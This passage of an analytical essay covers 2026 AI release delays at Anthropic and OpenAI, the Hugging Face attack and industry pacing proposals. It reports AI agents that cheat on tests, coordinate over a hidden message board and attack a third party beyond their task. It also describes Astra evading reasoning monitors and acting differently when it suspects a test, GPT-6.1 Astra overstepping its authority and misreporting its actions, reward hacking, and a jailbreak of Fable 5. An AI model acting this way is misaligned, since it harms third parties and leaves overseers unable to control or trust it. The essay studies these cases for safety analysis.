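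Critics also suspected a sales pitch. A company that calls its product too dangerous to sell also advertises its power. Ars Technica's *Mozilla* (2026) describes a debate over whether Anthropic was exaggerating an ordinary improvement. Anthropic expanded Glasswing one day after revealing that it had filed for a possible stock market listing, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos to 150 organizations across 15 countries* (2026).

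Outsiders could check much of Anthropic's claim, though its motive may have been mixed. AISI is a government body with no stake in Anthropic's share price, and Mozilla had little reason to exaggerate the number of flaws in its own browser. For many flaws still awaiting repair, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a description of the flaw. Once the flaw is repaired and the description is public, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that Anthropic didn't invent the finding later.

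In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that selling Mythos Preview to anyone with a credit card would have let attackers break into nearly all the world's software. AISI's tests don't support so broad a claim, because they left open whether the model could defeat good defenses. Withholding it could be justified even if the risk was smaller than he claims, because the public could still use other strong models, including Opus 4.7. Most people only had to use a less capable model for a few months.

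### The forced withdrawal of June 2026

On June 12, three days after Fable 5 came out, the US government imposed a different kind of delay. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign person could access its Mythos and Fable models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), this included Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers.

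The government did not publish the letter or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concludes that the most likely basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. This law lets the department privately tell a company that it needs a license for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Officials had often used such letters to stop chip sales to particular buyers in China, but never to cut off all foreigners from a product. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) also called the order unprecedented.

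Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter cited national security without giving details. The company understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to bypass its safeguards. Amazon researchers had used one to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

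Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company tested the same tasks on other models. Several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the exploit code, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. If this is right, the bypass gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic stood to benefit from that conclusion, but it also says that government researchers tested the safeguards and agreed they were very strong.

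Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30 after his department reassessed the risk that the models would reach the wrong people, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for jailbreak severity. The scale would rate jailbreaks by how much they add to existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, and how easy they are to use and find.

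Officials had some reason to act quickly, because they had learned of a bypass within days of the release and could not be sure how far it extended. Fable 5 was a closed model, so they could stop its use and later allow it again. A pause of a few days, while independent experts ran the same prompts on older models, would have been easy to defend.

However, the order lasted 18 days, and its terms did not fit the danger. The license rule applied only to foreigners, but a jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal. Just Security criticized the secrecy, which left other companies unable to tell whether their models might be next. It also noted speculation that the government was targeting Anthropic, which the Pentagon had already labeled a supply-chain risk. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a law with a transparent process. It argued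 that a general rule of withdrawing models over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases, since no developer can prevent every jailbreak.

The withdrawal also took Mythos 5 away from the partners who were using it to repair software. In Landolt and colleagues' game, this counts as an embargo, which slows both attackers and defenders and gives neither a head start. Some American partners got the model back after two weeks, while foreign partners waited longer. The reported bypass concerned Fable 5's safeguards, so the government could have suspended only that model and let the defenders continue their repairs while it investigated.

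## OpenAI's Astra models in 2026

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview mainly because of what attackers might do with it. OpenAI had an additional problem in July 2026, when AI agents it was testing attacked another company on their own. Over the next four months, OpenAI paused some of its training, slowed work on a model called Astra, and then released that model as GPT-6 Astra. In the same period, it shelved the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, and released GPT-6.2 Astra.

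### The Hugging Face incident

The attack on Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, began during ExploitGym, a test in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) must break into a program and retrieve a piece of data, the "flag," as proof. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened. Some tasks were accidentally impossible, and the agents assigned to them began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to share a message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then joined the attack.

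The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they wrongly assumed that the scoring system would also check how they got the flags, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Some joined in even though they had noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could remove confidential details. They also had to leave much of the reading to often unreliable AI agents. However, METR took no payment and says OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions beyond what the text acknowledges. One of the investigators called the incident "a major warning shot" in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

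In the release-date formula, a week of testing costs the company money but harms nobody else. In this case, the testing itself caused harm. Postponing a release would not have prevented that harm, and more weeks of the same tests would have given the agents more chances to attack someone. OpenAI therefore had to slow down work inside the company.

OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including part of Astra's, although Astra had not taken part in the attack. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI used the time to isolate its training systems better, monitor them more closely and raise its standards for alignment, meaning how well a model keeps to what its developers and users intend. The monitoring badly needed improvement because OpenAI had not learned of the attack until a week after it happened, according to Forlini's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's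 advanced cyber features* (2026). OpenAI then resumed smaller training runs but held back a large one until August 28.

OpenAI also concluded that the safeguards on its public products would have stopped the attack. If so, it had protected its products better than its experiments, a mistake similar to CrowdStrike's. CrowdStrike had tested its program code carefully but sent out threat updates with fewer checks.

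### What "critical" means

On August 7 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. The term comes from the company's safety framework, which it calls the Preparedness Framework. A model reaches the critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can do either of two things:

- find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them, at every level of severity, without human help
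- invent and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

A critical model needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. These safeguards must stop criminals from misusing the model and stop the model from doing harm that nobody asked for. Keeping the model private does not remove the second danger, as the July attack showed.

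OpenAI may release a model that reaches the threshold once it judges that its safeguards reduce the risk of severe harm enough, and no outside body has to agree. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reported that the company was also rewriting the framework that August because most of it dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were theoretical.

OpenAI slowed down before it had proof that Astra met the critical threshold. This was sensible, because a false alarm would set work back by some weeks, while a missed danger could lead to another attack by a more capable model. By September 1, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold.

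Much of OpenAI's evidence came from tests of hacking skill. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws, compared with 78.5% for OpenAI's previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'*. Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra again did much better than Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In trials led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account.

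*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an independent evaluation by the security company Irregular, reports that Astra solved 39% of the company's "Hard" challenges, compared with 17% for Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite." The critical threshold requires success against many well-protected systems, but OpenAI described full attacks on only a browser and an operating system. OpenAI therefore had to extrapolate to call Astra critical, and it chose the more cautious classification.

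### What changed before the September release

The table lists what OpenAI changed during each slowdown, including another pause in late September.

| Slowdown | What changed |
|---|---|
| Two weeks after the July attack | Better isolation and network controls, more monitoring, stricter alignment training |
| August, before GPT-6 Astra | Encryption of saved copies of the model, monitoring whenever the model used tools, alignment tests it had to pass before internal use, then a period of restricted use by staff |
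| Late September | No internet access for the most capable models in training |

The late-September pause shows that the first repairs were incomplete. An agent had got through a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, so OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models on tasks that involve tools. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that OpenAI resumed this training only after cutting off the models' internet access.

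OpenAI also worked on the model's behavior. The next table compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, using figures from OpenAI and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Astra did better in the first four rows and worse in the last two.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses jailbreak requests for hacking help | 59% | 91.5% |
| Attacks an off-limits system planted as bait during the hardest ExploitGym tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
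| Tries to get around a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Serious misaligned actions in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |
| Follows instructions about how to write its private reasoning | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Mentions in its reasoning that a simulated coding task may be a test | 2.8% | 9.6% |

The change in the fifth row makes the model harder to supervise, although it may look like an improvement. Before it answers, a model like Astra writes out a chain of thought, which OpenAI's monitoring software checks for signs of misconduct. Monitoring works best if the model cannot easily change what it writes there. In one test, OpenAI asked each model a history question and told it to think about something else. The earlier models' reasoning gave away the answer, but Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug by the window, then answered correctly.

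Astra's reasoning was also shorter and more often left out the evidence a monitor needs. In a simulation, OpenAI then told the model to sabotage company systems and hide what it was doing. A specialized monitor with access to both its actions and its reasoning caught almost every attempt, but Astra sometimes avoided setting off the highest alarm in OpenAI's regular system, which calls the security team. OpenAI saw no sign that Astra could disguise complex reasoning as unrelated text, so tasks that need a lot of written reasoning should still be hard to hide.

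The delay therefore let OpenAI monitor the model much more widely, although the model's reasoning revealed less. OpenAI wrote that it would not accept further losses "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model is aligned, but it did not define the limit.

### Whether the good scores can be trusted

Astra's better behavior could partly reflect its ability to recognize a test. Apollo Research, which looks for deception in AI models, had three days to test a near-final version. At one of the higher reasoning settings, 41.1% of Astra's samples included a mention of being tested. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior it saw were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

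OpenAI partly answered this concern by excluding the simulated coding tasks in which either model had mentioned a test. In the remaining tasks, Astra still took about 57% fewer serious misaligned actions than Sol. But those tasks could include some that Astra recognized as tests without writing so. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* calls this plausible because Astra seems to do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

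The UK AI Security Institute found a problem that OpenAI's tests had missed. It simulated a difficult hacking exercise in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. In 29.2% of runs, Astra went outside the exercise and completed a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. Greater skill may explain part of the difference, since a weaker model may try the same attack and fail. The institute also ran the test without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and Astra often considered that the setting might not be real.

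Clear instructions greatly reduced misbehavior. In one set of runs, Astra misbehaved in 60 of 499 when the rules did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. This is reassuring for users who write careful instructions, but most people do not list everything an agent must leave alone.

Both the bait test and the institute's simulation resemble the July attack, but Astra did better than Sol on one and worse on the other. A developer that relied on only one of these tests could have misjudged whether the delay had worked.

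### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3 to a limited set of organizations. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reported that paying customers would get it "in the coming days." More importantly, OpenAI restricted the model's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, including the US government and organizations that protect critical infrastructure, and planned to extend them to more defenders later. The few days of limited access were too short to reveal rare misconduct, so OpenAI relied more on its restrictions and on monitoring after the release.

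Forlini quotes a spokesperson as saying that the pauses and extra safety work had delayed Astra by "a certain number of weeks." Most users lost little from the delay, because GPT-5.6 Sol was less than two months old when Astra came out. OpenAI also warned that the new safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work after the release, including cyber defense, and that tasks run through its API would stop when this happened.

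Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, had welcomed the August pause. She argued that a developer should pause until it meets a reasonable safety standard, rather than for a fixed period. Axios also quotes Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom. He thought more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause, but expected its length to depend on market pressure and on how hard it was to verify alignment. Toner's approach is vulnerable to market pressure, because a company can decide early that it has met its own standard.

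### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to add GPT-6.1 Astra to ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October. On September 28, during a debate about slowing the whole industry, it announced that it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and for telling users what it had done.

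The Wall Street Journal broke the story, and other outlets summarized its report. The model was better at finishing complex tasks and less likely to give up early. But it sometimes continued without asking permission or used outside tools when this could be unsafe, according to Digital Trends, and it did not always report its actions accurately. Jain told The Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the newspaper did not name, according to The Free Press Journal's *More Deceptive Than Predecessor*.

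GPT-6.1 Astra had therefore improved in ways customers notice quickly and become worse in ways they might discover much later. A user can see at once that an agent has finished a task, but may not learn for weeks that it used a password without permission. If OpenAI had judged Astra mainly by users' first reactions, as it did with the April 2025 GPT-4o update, it could easily have released the model.

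The decision applied to only one model. OpenAI released at least two smaller members of the GPT-6.1 family, Sol and Terra, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers Terra's safety tests. Customers could also keep using GPT-6 Astra while they waited for a somewhat more capable agent. GPT-6.2 Astra arrived on November 17, roughly two to seven weeks after the October launch they would otherwise have had. OpenAI probably lost little training time. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, says that GPT-6.1 could be "trained largely within a week."

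Independent experts generally approved of the decision to halt the rollout. Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* quotes Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, who found it odd that anyone debated it. He said nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car "knowing that its brakes sometimes fail." The comparison is fair in one respect, because a user cannot correct an action that an agent conceals, just as a driver cannot work around brakes that fail without warning. But the right decision also depends on how often the fault occurs, and Baronchelli acknowledged that OpenAI had not released enough information to tell how likely the model was to cause harm.

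Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called the decision "great news" but wanted independent oversight of such choices. He also warned against simply training the model to pass the tests it had failed, because the fault could remain in situations the tests do not cover. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield thought that slowing development was beside the point and that governments should set enforceable limits.

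Doubts about voluntary decisions are reasonable. OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and decided that the model had failed. It deserves credit for that decision, but if it had decided that the model had passed, outsiders could not have checked.

### Is safety a part of quality?

Jain told reporters that "there's a trade off" between staying within scope and avoiding laziness when a task becomes difficult, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. But staying within scope is a matter of quality as well as safety, because an agent that deletes the wrong files is a bad product for its buyer, whatever else it can do. OpenAI advertises in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model waits for the user's input on consequential decisions.

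A small example shows how both views can be right. Suppose an agent meets 100 obstacles. Ninety are bugs it should overcome, and ten are limits it should respect, such as a file it has no permission to open. The table compares three agents.

| Agent | Bugs it gives up on | Limits it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Pushes through 80% of all obstacles | 18 | 8 |
| Pushes through 95% of all obstacles | 4.5 | 9.5 |
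| Pushes through 95% of bugs but only 5% of limits | 4.5 | 0.5 |

The first two agents cannot tell a bug from a limit, so they cannot avoid Jain's trade-off, in which more persistence reduces laziness but increases overreach. The second agent abandons 13.5 fewer bugs than the first but breaks 1.5 more limits. Switching to it is worthwhile only if breaking a limit does less than nine times as much harm as giving up on a bug. An unfinished task may waste an hour, while a leaked password can create far more than nine hours of work for a company.

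The third agent is better than the first in both columns because it has better judgment. GPT-6 Astra's judgment seems to have improved somewhat, since it was more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol yet tried to get around barriers much less often in OpenAI's tests. GPT-6.1 Astra apparently became more persistent without a matching improvement in judgment. A delay is most useful if the developer uses it to improve the model's judgment, because making the model more timid would only replace one fault with the other.

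The trade-off also does not explain the inaccurate reports, because an agent can work hard, fail and say so. Gray Swan, an AI security startup, points out that when training rewards a model for satisfying a check, the model may learn to skip the work the check is meant to verify. Such training could be a common cause of both faults, encouraging a model to break limits and to claim success it did not achieve.

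Safety and quality conflict when someone other than the customer bears the harm. A customer might prefer an agent that quietly gets past another company's login page. In July, the harm fell on Hugging Face, which was not the customer. If quality includes how rarely a product harms anyone, safety is part of quality, but buyers will not always pay for it.

### GPT-6.2 Astra and Gray Swan's comparison

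OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, the new model beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points and cost less than a third as much to run. OpenAI also charged 20% less per token, the small unit of text it uses for billing. Customers who had waited for GPT-6.1 Astra therefore got a better and cheaper model than the one they already had.

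Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's safety documentation, which reports mixed results. On most alignment tests the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported its work. It was better at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests, and it showed more awareness of being tested. It was also less resistant to jailbreaks, so OpenAI adjusted what it would refuse. It was OpenAI's first released model to reach the framework's "High" level for helping to improve AI itself.

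The omitted obstacles are awkward for OpenAI because inaccurate reporting was one of the two faults that had stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra may have had this fault to a much smaller degree, which OpenAI could settle by publishing both models' scores on the same tests. Mowshowitz was more alarmed by the model's skill at evading monitors, and wrote that OpenAI seemed to have no plan to fix it.

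In early December, Gray Swan published the first results of its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which includes a test of reward hacking, or cheating to pass a check without doing the task. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs across 25 scenarios, the lowest rate of any model tested. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, three other OpenAI models had the next-lowest rates, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 at 4.1%. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives rates of 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

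Gray Swan says it pays for these public tests itself and controls what it publishes. However, it helped test GPT-6 Astra before release, and its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Still, the gap between 0.8% and 50.9% is too large for a slight bias from these ties to explain.

A rate of 0.8% can still produce a lot of cheating. An agent with a 0.8% chance of cheating at each of 100 opportunities has a 55% chance of cheating at least once. The average could also hide a concentrated fault, because a model would have the same overall rate if it cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24.

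Gray Swan's ranking cannot establish whether shelving GPT-6.1 Astra made its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, more honest. The ranking omits the shelved model, so outsiders don't know whether its cheating rate was 1% or 20%. OpenAI models also took the next three places after GPT-6.2 Astra, which suggests that something common to OpenAI's training matters more than seven extra weeks of work on one model. GPT-6 Astra had already stopped attacking the bait in September, before the shelving. GPT-6.2 Astra may also have behaved well in some scenarios because it recognized them as tests.

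Cheating is also just one of the behaviors at issue. A model can complete a task honestly and still exceed its authority or leave an obstacle out of its final report. To measure what the delay achieved, OpenAI would have to run the shelved model and its successor through the same new tests, preferably ones that neither had seen in training. Even then, other changes to the model could account for part of the difference.

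The case for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra does not depend on that result. OpenAI knew the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, and customers already had the predecessor. Withholding the new model would have spared customers its faults even if GPT-6.2 Astra had turned out no better than GPT-6 Astra.

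## Anthropic's delayed training run and the call to slow the whole industry

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after training it. By late October 2026, Anthropic had decided to postpone a model before its training began. In November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a law that would slow every leading AI company. He called this pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so safety work can keep up. Anthropic had also held back its first Claude model, in 2022, while its rivals went ahead.

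### Acting alone in 2022

In 2022 Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, but kept it for research, partly because it feared a release would start a race. The race began anyway when OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, so Anthropic's restraint may have delayed it only by months. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* reports that Anthropic then opened Claude to a few approved users and released Claude 2 to the public in July 2023.

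In a March 2023 open letter, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute asked all developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Thousands of people signed the letter, but no leading company stopped.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says slowing AI development "made little sense" in 2023 because developers could not have used the time well. The models of that year could barely act on their own or deceive anyone, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can now see many of the faults they need to understand in current models, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

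He is probably right about alignment experiments. But companies could have used six months in 2023 to protect their models from theft or let in outside inspectors, and neither task needs a model that can deceive people. Anthropic was still working on both in late 2026.

### Why Amodei called for a slowdown

As late as August 2026, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report, according to Axios. In his September 12 essay, Amodei gave two reasons for changing course.

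One was recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build the next generation of models. He wrote that this was the main reason progress had become drastically faster since about that summer. The other was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, if it was as badly misaligned, could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He offered no calculation for that forecast.

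The evidence on the speed of progress is better. METR investigated Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* the following week. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and attributed about 80% of the speedup to AI. If so, Anthropic's pace would have risen by only about 20% without AI.

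The estimate comes largely from an index of test scores, which rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause. But the index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Staff said in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered this very weak evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most useful.

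Even the low end of the range would matter if the pace keeps rising. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion. People still directed the research, and AI mostly assisted.

### Three steps and five principles

Amodei's September essay proposed three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order:

- Every frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
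- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify that the other complies.

Anthropic immediately committed to admitting the evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the plan, and Altman promised to admit evaluators too, according to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, an essay on the blog The Algorithmic Bridge.

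On November 30 Amodei published "Part 2," which sets out five principles for a US law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes them in detail. The table compares them with what Anthropic was already doing.

| Principle | Anthropic's own practice | Proposed law for all frontier companies |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Before more powerful training runs | Before each frontier model's training and internal use, with reports of serious incidents |
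| Testing | Work with METR and government institutes | Tests by government or licensed firms, with power for regulators to block a model |
| Embedded evaluators | Access for METR, SecureBio and Accenture | The same kind of access everywhere |
| Limit on self-improvement | 14-day wait before a new model helps build its successor | 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend |
| Overall pace | Training run delayed at least six weeks | No training or release above set levels of capability without matching gains in safety |

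Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model gains most of its basic abilities. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied with the company's progress by January.

Separately, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the classifiers that detect misuse. It also limited its staff's use of one model while strengthening monitoring, as Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

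Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic said it had used the delay to move dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, with more than 100 others following. It had also repaired more than 18,000 security flaws in its internal systems and built restricted computing clusters to make its models harder to steal. This is a better use of a delay than repeating old tests, though the number of repairs does not show how much harder the models are to steal.

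The six-week delay is small compared with the acceleration METR measured. If Anthropic made no progress for six weeks of a year and worked at its doubled pace for the other 46, it would still make about 1.8 years of progress at the old rate. Smaller experiments also continue during the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

### How much a waiting period would slow research

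Amodei compares the proposed 60-to-90-day wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The wait is meant to keep self-improvement from compounding before people have studied the new model. During the wait, a company could use the model for safety work but not to make later models more capable.

Anthropic finished an unreleased model, which METR calls Model 2, in July, then Model 3 in August or September and Model 4 in September or October. A 90-day rule would have kept Model 2 out of capability research until about October, too late to help build its immediate successor, Model 3. Under the 14-day rule, it could have joined by mid-August, possibly early enough to help.

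The company would lose much less than 90 days of progress, because researchers could keep using older models. If the new model made research 20% faster than the old one did, a 90-day wait would set the company back by about 15 days. The loss would grow if each new model sped up research much more than the last, which is also when the wait would be most useful.

### Why a shared delay is different

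When one company delays, others can overtake it. Suppose the leading company is g weeks ahead of its nearest rival and delays its next model by d weeks. If the rival keeps to its schedule, the industry reaches that level of capability later by

min(d, g) weeks,

the smaller of the two numbers. With a four-week lead, a six-week delay would postpone the frontier by four weeks and leave the company two weeks behind. A company that was not leading would postpone it by nothing. If every company waited six weeks, the frontier would move by the full six and nobody would lose their place.

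A delay by one company can make its own model safer, which is valuable if the main danger is an accident with that model. It is much less useful for giving governments, hospitals or software maintainers time to prepare, because a rival may release a similar model by the original date.

Companies have another reason to race, which can be shown with invented payoffs. Suppose an accident at either of two companies would hurt both, so each delay reduces risk by an amount worth 2 to each company. A company that delays alone also loses customers to its rival, and those customers are worth 3. The table gives the first company's total gain.

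| | Rival delays | Rival goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Company delays | 4 | −1 |
| Company goes ahead | 5 | 0 |

Whatever its rival does, each company gains 1 more by going ahead than by waiting. Both therefore go ahead and gain nothing, although each would have gained 4 if both had waited. A fine of more than 1 for breaking an agreement to wait would make waiting the better choice. But if inspectors caught only a quarter of violations, the fine would have to be more than 4. A shared delay therefore depends on both penalties and verification.

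Amodei hopes that good behavior can spread without penalties. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies often become more interested in the practice. In the example, a company would delay even if no other company did, as long as its reputation for caution brought in recruits and customers worth more than 1. But Amodei doesn't rely on this, and writes that only a law can ensure that most companies comply.

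A researcher quoted by Fortune (2026) said that companies keep building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. When Anthropic refused some military uses of Claude in early 2026, OpenAI announced its own deal for classified networks within hours of the government's response, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026).

### Pachocki's shared thresholds

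Companies that agree to slow down also need to agree on when to do it. On November 22, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers would not train beyond the first limit until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough, for example by finding a successor to monitoring a model's written reasoning.

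A model's loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct next token. Log-perplexity is the average loss over many tokens, so lower is better. The table uses OpenAI's figures for its own code, taken from The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). Assuming those figures use natural logarithms, the middle column, e raised to minus the log-perplexity, is the typical probability the model gives to the correct token.

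| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What OpenAI reports or expects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 47% | A model that began to solve open mathematics problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Further transformative abilities |

Small improvements in prediction can therefore accompany large changes in what a model can do. That makes the measure sensitive, but a limit set slightly too high could miss an important advance.

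Pachocki himself lists several weaknesses of perplexity as a measure. Companies test on different data, the lowest possible perplexity is unknown, and written reasoning makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity. A company held at a perplexity limit could therefore keep advancing by training its models to reason longer. This is presumably why he would combine perplexity with other measurements.

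Amodei called the measure a step toward a common yardstick. He also prefers limits on capability to limits on computing power, because a company can pass capability limits by making its models safer. He wants a government agency to set the thresholds and has not proposed any values himself. Hours after "Part 2" appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on superintelligence that rely on standards agreed among companies and give government no specific role.

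### Rivals, China and delayed benefits

President Trump rejected the September proposal, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins." Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang also opposed it. Their strongest argument is that Amodei's law would bind only American companies. Chinese developers have released new flagship open-weight models nearly every month this year. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that one of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored within 0.6 points of GPT-6 Astra on one index. Google also released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18.

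Amodei replies that American companies are sometimes 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones and can use part of that lead to work on safety. Six weeks is about 12% to 23% of it. He would protect the rest by controlling chip exports and Chinese access to foreign data centers. If the lead is as small as it appears in some rankings, companies have less time to use for safety, although a model that matches another on a test may be weaker in practice.

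A delay can even protect a company's lead if the company uses the time to prevent theft, since a thief who copied the model would catch up at once. But if preventing theft were the only benefit, a six-week delay would be worthwhile only if it lowered the chance of losing the whole lead to theft by at least 12 to 23 percentage points. That is a large reduction for one model. Better security also protects later models, so the reduction needed is smaller, but the case for waiting still depends mostly on alignment.

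The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, was also hostile, calling the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and exclude the country from governing the technology. Amodei wants China to cooperate on safety while the United States restricts China's supply of chips, and Chinese officials may see little reason to cooperate on those terms. He argues that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions before reaching any agreement with China.

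Another objection is that waiting delays AI's benefits, and Amodei has argued this forcefully. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. About 60 million people die each year, so if a slowdown postponed all of those cures by six weeks, millions more people could die.

One company's six-week delay would almost certainly postpone benefits such as new drugs by much less than six weeks, because scientists can keep using existing models, other companies continue to build new ones, and a new drug still needs trials that take years. A long delay for the whole industry would postpone these benefits far more, so its supporters need to show that it would prevent a correspondingly large harm. Amodei answers that progress will still seem fast.

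### Whether anyone can check the delay

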